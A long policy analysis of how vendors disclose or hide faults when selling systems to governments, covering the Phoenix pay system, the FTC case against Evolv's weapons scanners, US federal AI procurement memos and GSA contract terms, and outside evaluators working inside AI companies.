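In Canada, the buyer's own managers withheld the warnings about the Phoenix pay system. The main source is the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). Phoenix was to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 federal employees in 101 departments and agencies. The department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, hired IBM in June 2011 after a public competition.

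IBM told the department early on, in spring 2012, that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and introduce, 77% more than the approved budget of C$155 million. The three executives who ran the project worked with IBM to cut it to fit the budget rather than ask for more money. They removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including the processing of requests for retroactive pay, such as the extra pay owed to someone who had stood in for a manager. They also decided not to test some functions, and shortened the gap between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two.

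The department had planned to pilot Phoenix in one department first. In June 2015, the executives cancelled the pilot because the system was unstable and had major defects in critical functions, and rescheduling would have delayed the launch. Payroll staff never completed their final tests, and nobody tested the system as a whole.

The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions that the department had said it needed for launch. Thirty were missing. About 16 others had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them. In all, roughly two in five of those checked were missing or had failed.

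By then, the department had made it hard to turn back. It planned to replace about 1,200 payroll posts with 550, most of them at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Before the move, each payroll adviser looked after 184 employees on average. The department expected this to rise to 200 at Miramichi and 400 once Phoenix was running. In July 2015 it learned that the new, less experienced staff could manage only about 150, but it kept the target of 400. When other departments raised doubts about the launch, officials replied that there was not enough money or staff to keep the old system running.

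Warnings reached the executives from several directions in the last weeks:

- Fourteen departments and agencies, including some of the largest, reported significant concerns, among them incomplete and failed tests.
- The consulting company Gartner, which the Treasury Board Secretariat had hired, warned on 11 February 2016 that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments and running the old system alongside.
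- Another company, S.i. Systems, found security risks and untested contingency plans, but concluded that Phoenix was ready. The executives had approved its questions and its list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project.

On 18 February, the executives told the deputy minister, the department's most senior civil servant, that everything was ready for Phoenix to launch. In their briefing documents, they mentioned none of the significant problems they knew about. The deputy minister had no other source of information, because the executives or people who reported to them led almost every committee on the project. The department had also planned four internal audits of Phoenix but did none of them. The launch began on 24 February.

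This time employees could see the fault in their pay, so it could not stay hidden. The auditors calculated that 30% of employees had errors in their pay in early April 2016, and 51% a year later. By June 2017, the government had overpaid or underpaid its staff by a total of more than C$520 million.

The deputy minister was misinformed whether or not the executives deliberately hid what they knew. The auditors read the emails of ten senior officials, including all three executives, and found that the executives had put schedule and budget ahead of a working system. But the auditors also questioned whether the executives fully understood how bad the problems were. People who have explained away each warning may sincerely say that all is well, which is close to the "deaf effect" described earlier.

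The auditors examined government departments, not IBM's records, so they could not determine whether IBM knew of faults that it never reported. But the executives already knew enough to stop the launch, so more candor from IBM would probably have made little difference unless it had reported the faults to the executives' superiors.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner that uses electromagnetic fields and AI to look for weapons while people keep their coats and bags on. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against misleading advertising, sued its maker, Evolv, in November 2024. The scanners were then in more than 800 schools in 40 states, according to the FTC, and contracts generally committed schools for several years. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut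 labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*, Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, had said that its systems "have the signatures for all the weapons that are out there".

Evolv had evidence that its Express scanner did not detect all weapons. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, had tested the scanner and written a confidential report. Express missed large knives in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%), though with so few trials the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 63%. It caught nearly all guns. The testers recommended "full-transparency to potential customers", according to Truth in Advertising, a consumer group.

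But Evolv advertised the test to schools as validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the FTC's allegation that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report and sponsored lunches at its conferences. If this is true, a school that asked for independent evidence would have received evidence that Evolv had helped edit.

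The faults became public through a mistaken release and a stabbing. WCNC Charlotte reported that the centre released the private report by mistake when answering a public records request from IPVM, which researches security products. In October 2022, a pupil carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner at a school in Utica, New York, and stabbed another student. The school superintendent later said an investigation had found that the system "was not designed to detect knives", according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*. Evolv also had to correct a claim that the British government had tested its scanners.

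After the stabbing, the school made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of the people without a weapon set it off, a school of 1,000 pupils would have to search about 500 each morning. Avoiding such searches was supposed to be the scanner's main benefit over a metal detector. In 2023, Evolv offered a setting meant to detect more knives, and told customers that it would still miss some, raise more false alarms and might require more staff. The company gave this franker description only after the private results had become public.

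Evolv neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations. It says the FTC questioned only its past marketing of the product and did not challenge the product's core efficacy (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*). The case was about advertising, so the FTC did not need to decide how well the scanner works in general. Evolv now lists several later tests, including one by the Department of Homeland Security in 2025, but customers have to request the reports, and one is available only under a confidentiality agreement (Evolv).

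#### The subway trial

Evolv was fairly open about the limits of its weapons scanners in subways. George had said that subways were "not a good use case" because of interference from the railway, according to *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Powered Weapons Scanner Maker for Misleading Claims*. New York City still tried the scanners in its subway in summer 2024, and the police reported 118 false alerts and no guns in 2,749 scans.

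The finding about guns proves very little. If one passenger in 10,000 carried a gun, the city would expect about 0.3 guns in that many scans, so even a perfect scanner would probably have found none. The false alert rate of about 4.3% is more informative, because it would mean some 4,300 unnecessary searches for every 100,000 passengers. To learn how many guns the scanners miss, testers would have to carry guns through them.

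The trial was still a better way to buy than what many schools did, because the city learned of the problems from a short experiment before making any large order.

#### The right to cancel

The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts with Evolv. The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave 60 days to do so to schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. They would owe nothing further once the cancellation took effect, but Evolv did not have to refund what they had already paid. The order excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or deployed extra ones more than 45 days after first using the system.

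These exclusions presumably cover customers who had seen the product at work or could look after themselves. This reasoning is only partly convincing, because a month's pilot reveals false alarms, which staff have to deal with, but nobody notices when the scanner misses a knife. A large district can also order 15 scanners at once based on a brochure.

The order also imposed no fine on Evolv. Ferguson supported the right to cancel but thought it was at the edge of the FTC's legal power. His fellow commissioner Holyoak (2024) backed the complaint but opposed the right to cancel. If the agency can do little more than this, a vendor that misleads buyers risks mainly its reputation and the contracts it won by misleading them.

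Even the contracts may be fairly safe. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that schools stayed with Evolv. They may have been satisfied, since the scanners do find weapons and may deter pupils from bringing them, but they may also have been reluctant to write off what they had spent. A district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools, according to NBC Chicago. The district's records show that the scanners found five knives and repeatedly raised alarms over items such as laptops.

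### What vendors leave out of AI FactSheets

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026) examines what a larger group of vendors than the few involved in scandals routinely tells government buyers. It studies the AI FactSheet, a form vendors fill in, with 23 open-ended questions about how a system works, what data it learned from and how well it performs. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, designed the form, and more than 300 public bodies use it.

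The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers separately scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific and detailed), using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and then resolved their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for this. They disclosed much less about their training data, and 22 got the lowest score for that. One wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

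Of the 39 vendors, 21 gave no performance results, although the form asks for them. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the other vendors explained its tests fully, so no vendor earned the top score. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which an agency can't interpret without knowing what the questions were. Others answered with business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time.

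A few vendors were more candid. The maker of an office chatbot reported a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%. A buyer can use that figure to plan for about one unsatisfactory answer in five, but it makes the vendor look worse than a competitor that simply claims "high accuracy". More than half of the vendors gave no results, so the unravelling that would push silent vendors to publish has clearly not happened here.

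The vendors gave several reasons for their caution:

- **Public records.** Anything they write to a government may become public. One said that the information "could get right into your competitor's hands".
- **Trade secrets.** Vendors regard their prompts and their ways of adapting a model as their advantage over rivals.
- **Legal risk.** Small companies in particular have few lawyers to tell them what is safe to disclose.
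- **Other companies' models.** Many vendors build on a model such as GPT-4 and don't know what data it learned from.

These reasons explain some omissions better than others. A vendor that rents a model from OpenAI can't describe the training data, but it can test its own product and publish the score. Publishing an error rate wouldn't reveal a secret method either, but it might well lose the vendor a sale. Several vendors saw the FactSheet as a chance to advertise, and the coalition publishes many completed forms in a searchable registry, which encourages that use.

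Agencies did not always ask vendors for more information. One official did not want technical detail and cared only about how the product solved the problem. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete. Another official got better answers by assuring the vendor that the questions were not a trap. Staff and auditors on the state IT project did something similar when they agreed in advance on what reports should contain.

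Kuehnert and colleagues say explicitly that they are not accusing the vendors of bad faith. An empty box is poor evidence of a hidden fault, because the vendor may have good results that it prefers to show in private, or may never have run a test. The sample probably makes the industry look more open than it is, since these companies had chosen to join a scheme to increase openness. The researchers also worked closely with the coalition, though their conclusions are hardly favourable to its form. They advise agencies to treat a FactSheet as the start of a conversation and to get their evidence of quality elsewhere.

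### What such cases can prove

Horizon, Phoenix and Evolv are known because undisclosed faults eventually became public, so they can't show how often vendors hide faults. Suppose vendors know of serious faults in 1,000 government systems. If they hide the faults in 5% of these systems and 60% of the hidden cases come out, the public learns of 30 cases. If they hide the faults in 30% and only 10% of the hidden cases come out, the public also learns of 30, although vendors hid six times as many.

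Some kinds of fault are also much more likely to become public than others. Employees notice when their pay is wrong. Subpostmasters knew they had not taken the missing money, but they still needed about 20 years to prove that the software was at fault. A person whose benefit claim is wrongly rejected by an AI tool may never learn that a tool was involved. The known cases are therefore probably a poor guide to AI systems whose errors are spread thinly over many people.

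Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Before the launch, officials openly told other departments that Phoenix had more than 100 outstanding defects, but large software systems often go into service with many known defects. Without the defect lists from successful launches, nobody can say whether that number was unusual. The missing functions and the cancelled pilot are stronger evidence, because they would have worried a careful manager at the time.

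Vendors sometimes fail to disclose a fault because they do not know about it. The Canadian auditors found that some weaknesses in Phoenix emerged only after departments began using it. Unmeasured error rates probably make this more common with AI. To prove concealment, an investigator has to show that particular people knew of the fault before the buyer decided and kept it from the buyer. Even then, what an engineer knew cannot always be attributed to the company. The inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew about false figures before the rollout, but this does not establish who else in the company knew.

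The three cases also give only limited support to the idea that early commitment leads vendors to hide faults. Evolv allegedly misled schools to win contracts, and it would have had that motive even if every school had waited for an independent report. At the Post Office, the silence about faults lasted long after the vendor had secured the order, and it suited the buyer as well. IBM already had the contract when it told its customer about the higher cost. Early commitment did more visible damage to the buyers, most clearly in Canada, where the department had given up the staff it needed to keep the old system running.

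The cases show that a system can go into use while the vendor's staff know of a serious fault, even when the buyer's staff know too. To find out how often this happens, and whether early commitment makes it worse, auditors would have to choose purchases at random, including successful ones. They could then compare the vendor's list of faults on the day of each award with the faults the buyer had heard about by then.

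## What do current rules ask of a buyer before it commits?

Schools that bought Evolv's weapons scanners relied on a test report the company had allegedly helped edit. A US federal agency buying such scanners for its own buildings would now have to test them before choosing a vendor, though only "to the greatest extent practicable". That rule comes from *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), an April 2025 memo that officials usually call M-25-22. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues policy to federal agencies for the White House.

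### What M-25-22 requires and what it encourages

M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies put out for offers on or after 30 September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date. It does not apply to intelligence agencies or to national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks, so the memo excludes many of the Pentagon's most sensitive purchases. It also exempts common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. An agency may therefore acquire AI outside these rules when a vendor adds a chatbot to ordinary software.

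Vought uses "must" for some steps and "should" or "encouraged" for others.

| Stage | Agencies must | Agencies should, or may |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identify likely uses and risks, and judge as far as practicable whether any use is high-impact | Bring in specialists from across the agency |
| Market research | No firm duty | See products tested in conditions close to real use, and define the results they want |
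| Solicitation | Set terms on data and intellectual property, and disclose high-impact uses when practicable | Ask for proposals that reduce lock-in |
| Selection | Test the proposed systems as far as practicable | Consider a test environment on their own networks, and check for new risks |
| Contract | Secure the right to evaluate the system regularly, and include protection against lock-in | Require notice of new features, and make new versions meet performance standards |
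| Use | Authorise the system to operate, and oversee its performance | Review its value periodically, and set criteria for retiring it |
| Exit | No firm duty | Work with the vendor to recover data and rights |

Even some of the firm duties are qualified. For example, agencies must include the contract terms only "where applicable". Some flexibility is sensible, because the same memo covers a cheap transcription tool and a system that screens benefit claims. But that flexibility also makes it hard to show that an agency has broken the rules.

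Vought suggests that agencies judge vendors partly on their pricing. He favours uniform public prices over minimum spends, bulk deals and exclusive discounts, which encourage agencies to concentrate their spending on one supplier. GSA's one-dollar chatbot deals fit this advice badly, though its newer OpenAI deal fits better because it has no minimum spend.

### Do agencies have to use data the vendor has not seen?

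When evaluating proposals, "agencies must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" to understand what each system can and cannot do. Vought does not specify how many cases to test, who should run the test or what result should rule a vendor out. An agency could probably comply by watching each vendor's staff run ten examples they chose themselves.

The memo addresses hidden data later, in a list of terms for monitoring a system under contract. An agency that carries out an independent evaluation must use data it has defined itself. Those data "should not be accessible to the vendor" and should be as close as possible to real cases. The memo thus advises agencies to hide the data but does not require it, and the advice covers evaluations done after the agency has signed. Agencies may also leave these evaluations to the vendor, but they must then monitor the work closely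 and ask for results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

An agency can still use hidden data before award, and doing so often takes little work. A tester might need a minute to carry a knife through a scanner, so 299 walk-throughs would take about five hours. Once the claims office's clerks had worked out the right answers for 299 forms, the office could reuse those forms and answers for every bidder, so testing five tools would take little more work than testing one.

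Testing may be impracticable if an agency is buying a tool for an emergency that has already begun, or if 20 companies have made offers, though with 20 offers the agency could still test the best three.

The memo also leaves some doubt about which purchases it covers. When Vought sets the start date, he mentions new contracts and extensions of old ones, but not orders under existing contracts, which is how FEMA bought its disaster-planning tool. A lawyer might argue that such an order is itself a contract, but the memo would be clearer if it said whether these orders are covered.

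### Extra duties for high-impact AI

On the same day, OMB issued stricter rules for high-impact AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the security of government buildings and decisions on benefits. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

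This memo, known as M-25-21, requires agencies to take seven steps for each high-impact use:

- Test the system before deployment.
- Assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help to develop it.
- Monitor its performance and any harm it does.
- Train the people who operate it.
- Provide suitable human oversight.
- Offer people a timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate.
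- Let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these steps, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

The test must come before deployment, but it can come after the contract is awarded. The claims office could sign a three-year contract in January and run its test in June. If the tool failed, the office could not use it for claims, but it might still owe the vendor money unless the contract made payment depend on the test.

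The memo also allows an agency that cannot examine the model itself to send evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. This is a weak test, because a dishonest vendor could have its staff correct the answers by hand first. For 299 forms that would take about 25 hours, which is little work for a $10 million contract. The office could prevent this by running the tool itself, or by sending the forms and demanding the answers within minutes. Elsewhere in the memo, Vought encourages agencies to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data, but that check would not reveal corrections made by hand.

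Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The memo doesn't define "limited". If the claims office ran a six-month pilot on 5% of its million yearly claims, the tool would handle 25,000 claims. Under the memo, agencies should still take the seven steps where practicable during a pilot, and let people opt out when possible. The exemption makes it easier to gather evidence from real use, though the tool's errors still affect claimants.

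A chief AI officer can also waive any of the seven steps for a particular system by finding in writing that the step would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. These requirements act as a check on waivers because they make skipped tests public. However, the same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and may be too ready to see a slow test as an impediment.

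### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

In December 2025, OMB added rules for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), memo M-26-04, implements an executive order against "woke AI" that President Trump signed in July. Under the memo, contracts must address two principles. Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means it doesn't slant its answers in favour of a dogma.

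Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data (often called a model card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own tests for bias and accuracy.

Truth-seeking overlaps with reliability, especially in how a model handles uncertainty. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another declines 25 and gets 72 of the other 75 right. The second gives fewer right answers, but 96% of its answers are correct, compared with 80% for the first. A benefits office might well prefer the second model, and M-26-04 gives the office a reason to ask when a model declines to answer.

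But a vendor can meet the minimum with general documents written for all its customers, and these won't show how often the model makes errors on the agency's own tasks. For example, a chatbot could be completely neutral and still quote last year's benefit rates.

The remedies are also uneven. Vought tells agencies to make the relevant requirements of M-26-04 material to payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. In M-25-22, he only encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards. An agency can still write a strict standard for errors into its contract, but it is under less pressure to do so.

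In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that M-26-04 relies on vendors to evaluate themselves. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has long pressed OMB for stricter rules. She notes that xAI's updated model card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". She has also interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, who all agreed that robust, independent evaluation is needed.

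An agency buying a chatbot must follow both M-25-22 and M-26-04, because the later memo complements the earlier one. This weakens Hickok's further objection that M-26-04 omits the independent evaluation found in M-25-22. She also objects that users' reports go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. This is true of the vendor's channel, but agencies must also set up their own process for staff to report bad answers.

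Hickok's criticism of how the rules treat existing contracts is stronger. Agencies should add the new terms to these contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. She says xAI signed an 18-month deal in September 2025, so agencies could use Grok until early 2027 without the new terms.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their policies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates: one for choosing which documents officials need from vendors, one for telling bidders what to submit, and one with wording for the contract. Staff must comply with the two principles but can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

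M-26-04 exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply its requirements to them. The models on the Pentagon's classified networks may therefore not have to meet even these requirements. Where they apply, the templates should help officials get more consistent paperwork, but the Pentagon would still have to run its own tests to learn how reliable a model is at military tasks.

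### GSA's contract clause

GSA has turned some of OMB's advice into a binding contract clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI in general. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that by June GSA had narrowed the clause to large language models. The final version took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets GSA use it before formal rulemaking. Officials can also add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to include the clause in the November update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that other agencies use.

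*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) sets out the main terms. A contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes the model's output worse or more biased, or weakens its safeguards. The government may run automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time. The contractor must also use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate, which is much vaguer than a maximum error rate.

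The claims office handles about 19,000 claims a week. If an update raised the tool's error rate from 1% to 3%, the office could make about 380 extra mistakes in the seven days before it heard from the vendor. The vendor also has to notice the change, and it may not test its updates on claim forms.

The seven-day duty applies to changes, so it does not cover a fault that existed when the agency signed. The clause also applies only to AI systems in which a language model is a material part, so it would not have covered FEMA's storm-damage tool unless that tool met this condition.

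If the government terminates an order because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the order's value. If removing a system bought under a $10 million order cost $4 million, the contractor would owe $2.5 million and the agency would have to pay the other $1.5 million. A cap makes bidding less risky for small firms, but it leaves the buyer with part of the cost of lock-in.

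| | M-25-22 | M-25-21, high-impact AI | M-26-04, language models | GSA clause, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before award | Required as far as practicable | Required only before deployment | Documents only | Applies after award |
| Independent data | Encouraged | Agency may send its data to the vendor | Vendor's own results, if requested | Government may run its own assessments |
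| Notice of updates | Encouraged | Agency monitors for changes | Agencies should consider asking for new documents | Seven days, for harmful changes |
| Fault reporting | Encouraged through vendor monitoring | Users and the public can comment | Users can report answers that violate the principles | 72 hours, for material violations of the clause |
| Exit | Protection against lock-in | Agency must stop non-compliant use | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation | Suspension at any time; removal costs capped at 25% |

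### Government access before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models before their release. This could help buyers, but only if the people with access test for what buyers need to know and share the results. For example, the claims office could not learn how well a model reads handwriting from an evaluation of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

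Agencies could make early access more useful by preparing their own tests. If the claims office kept 299 hidden forms ready, government testers could test each new model on them and give the office a result by the day of release. This would also suit the Pentagon, whose January strategy calls for new models within 30 days of their release. But companies can decline to take part, and a vendor may change a model between the test and the sale. An agency would still need to test the version it was buying, along with any software the vendor had built around it.

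### Rules in other countries

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions about the public. Federal departments must complete an impact assessment and test the data and model for unintended bias before they put such a system into production. As under M-25-21, they can sign the contract before doing either. A department that uses proprietary software must also obtain every released version and keep the right to test the software for an audit or a court case. That requirement would be hard to apply to a chatbot that runs only on the vendor's computers.

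The EU has model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, which it updated in March 2025. They are voluntary and follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under them, the supplier has to test the system before delivery and correct it if it does not conform. The clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so the buyer still has to decide what happens to payment if the system fails a test. The EU has postponed the Act's own duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a public buyer that wants these protections may have to negotiate them.

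Britain has relied mainly on guidance. Its 2020 *Guidelines for AI Procurement* advise buyers to avoid lock-in, avoid systems whose workings they cannot inspect, and plan for a system's whole life. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses that agencies can adapt.

Contract clauses, whether American, European or Australian, bind a vendor only after it signs. They can require the vendor to give notice of updates, report faults and let the buyer leave the contract, but they can't require anyone to test a system before the contract is awarded. To require that, a government has to instruct its own buyers, as OMB has done in M-25-22.

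### Do agencies follow the rules?

OMB wanted GSA to build an online repository where agencies would share what they learned from buying AI. Officials at all four agencies whose purchases GAO examined, including GSA, said they were not prepared to contribute because their own policies did not require them to collect lessons. M-25-22 says only that agencies "should" contribute, so failing to do so may not break any rule. Without those lessons, an agency writing its first test requirement for a claims tool may not be able to copy one that worked elsewhere.

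GAO's audit can't show whether agencies now test AI systems before awarding contracts, because the latest contract in its sample dates from February 2025, two months before OMB issued M-25-22. To find out, auditors would have to examine contracts from late 2025 onwards and ask for the test results.

The 2025 inventory has gaps in its information on risk measures for high-impact AI, which suggest that many agencies had a lot left to do. The gaps do not prove a breach, because agencies had until April 2026 to document the seven steps. The inventory was also late. Hickok reports that the government had published no entries when the November 2025 deadline passed.

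People outside government can do little to enforce these rules. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so if an untested tool wrongly rejected someone's claim, that person probably could not sue on the basis of the memo alone. Enforcement depends mainly on OMB and the agencies' own officials.

The Pentagon has to oversee its own use of AI in national security systems. In 2022, it assigned one office to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026, that office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department counted 378 AI uses that month, or 126 for each person in the office. Even with all ten posts filled, each person would have had about 38, so the office would have had to rely heavily on programmes' own accounts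 of their systems.

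## What would make a vendor report faults early?

An oversight office with three people will learn of most faults only if somebody reports them. In the base case of the disclosure model, a vendor with an order worth $100 million in profit had a 50% chance of losing it by disclosing a fault. If the vendor hid the fault, it had a 20% chance of being discovered and facing a $50 million penalty, so hiding it was the better choice financially. A buyer can try to reverse this by making disclosure safer, discovery more likely or the penalty larger.

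| Change to the base case | Average cost of disclosing | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper for the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $30 million | Hiding, by $20 million |
| The buyer promises not to cancel over promptly reported faults, which cuts the chance of losing the order to 10% | $10 million | $30 million | Disclosing, by $20 million |
| Independent testing raises the chance of discovery to 60% | $50 million | $90 million | Disclosing, by $40 million |
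| The penalty rises to $200 million | $50 million | $60 million | Disclosing, by $10 million |

Each change is enough by itself on paper. Real buyers have less control over these numbers than the table implies.

### Making it safer to report

Aviation has the best-known system of protected reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain in the same way. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

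NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA can still record a violation, but it normally imposes no penalty on someone who reported it within 10 days, if the mistake was not deliberate and involved no crime or accident. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent in more than two million reports, so people will report their own mistakes when it is safe to do so. How many accidents the reports prevented is hard to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same years.

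An anonymous reporting system for AI faults, like the one pilots use, would probably work better for engineers than for companies. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, so a report without a name is hard to trace. But if only two companies sell a tool that reads benefit claims, any detailed report will identify the vendor. An engineer at one of them could still be anonymous, and engineers usually learn of faults first.

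In a June 2026 draft, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a single Defense Department framework for protected disclosure, incident reports and the handling of vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Daniel Ho of Stanford has urged lawmakers to supplement pre-release tests with adverse-event reporting, so that the government learns about the technology as people use it.

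For companies, the protection has to come from the buyer's promise, and the vendor has to believe it. If the vendor thinks the agency is as likely to break its promise as to keep it, it will estimate a 30% chance of losing the order, halfway between 10% and 50%. Disclosing the fault then costs $30 million, the same as hiding it. An official who will have changed jobs by the time a fault appears can't offer much reassurance, so the promise needs to be in the contract.

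The promise can also excuse a bad product. The FAA lets airlines avoid fines if they report their own violations and fix them promptly. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for about another week, and inspections found cracks in six. A year later, after two of its own inspectors had blown the whistle, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine. It settled for $7.5 million.

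The FAA should have spared Southwest the fine and grounded the aircraft. An agency buying AI can likewise promise to keep the contract while reserving the right to suspend the system until the vendor fixes it. Suppose a suspension lasts two months of a three-year contract and costs the vendor $5.6 million, a proportionate share of its profit. With a 10% chance of cancellation, disclosing the fault costs about $15 million on average, still half the cost of hiding it. Suspension also protects the public in the meantime, provided the agency has another way to do the work.

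The contract should limit how long the protection lasts. Otherwise, a vendor could keep the order indefinitely by repeatedly reporting a fault it had failed to repair. This would bring back the problem Levitt and Snyder identified, in which a vendor that made little effort collects the same reward as one that was unlucky.

### Letting outsiders look inside

Outside testers make a company's reporting more honest only if the company doesn't control them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan showed this in an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and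 had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The AI companies' recent arrangements with outside evaluators meet only some of those conditions. In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, although it can require some redactions.

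These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on an internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block its publication. Anthropic did not block it or redact anything, but readers of a favourable review cannot be sure that an unfavourable one would have been published.

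OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce has published its terms in some detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, as has Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
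|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Company's control over the report | Can redact non-public information, but not veto the report | Can request redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
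| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | Which requests for access OpenAI refused | How redactions affected its conclusions |

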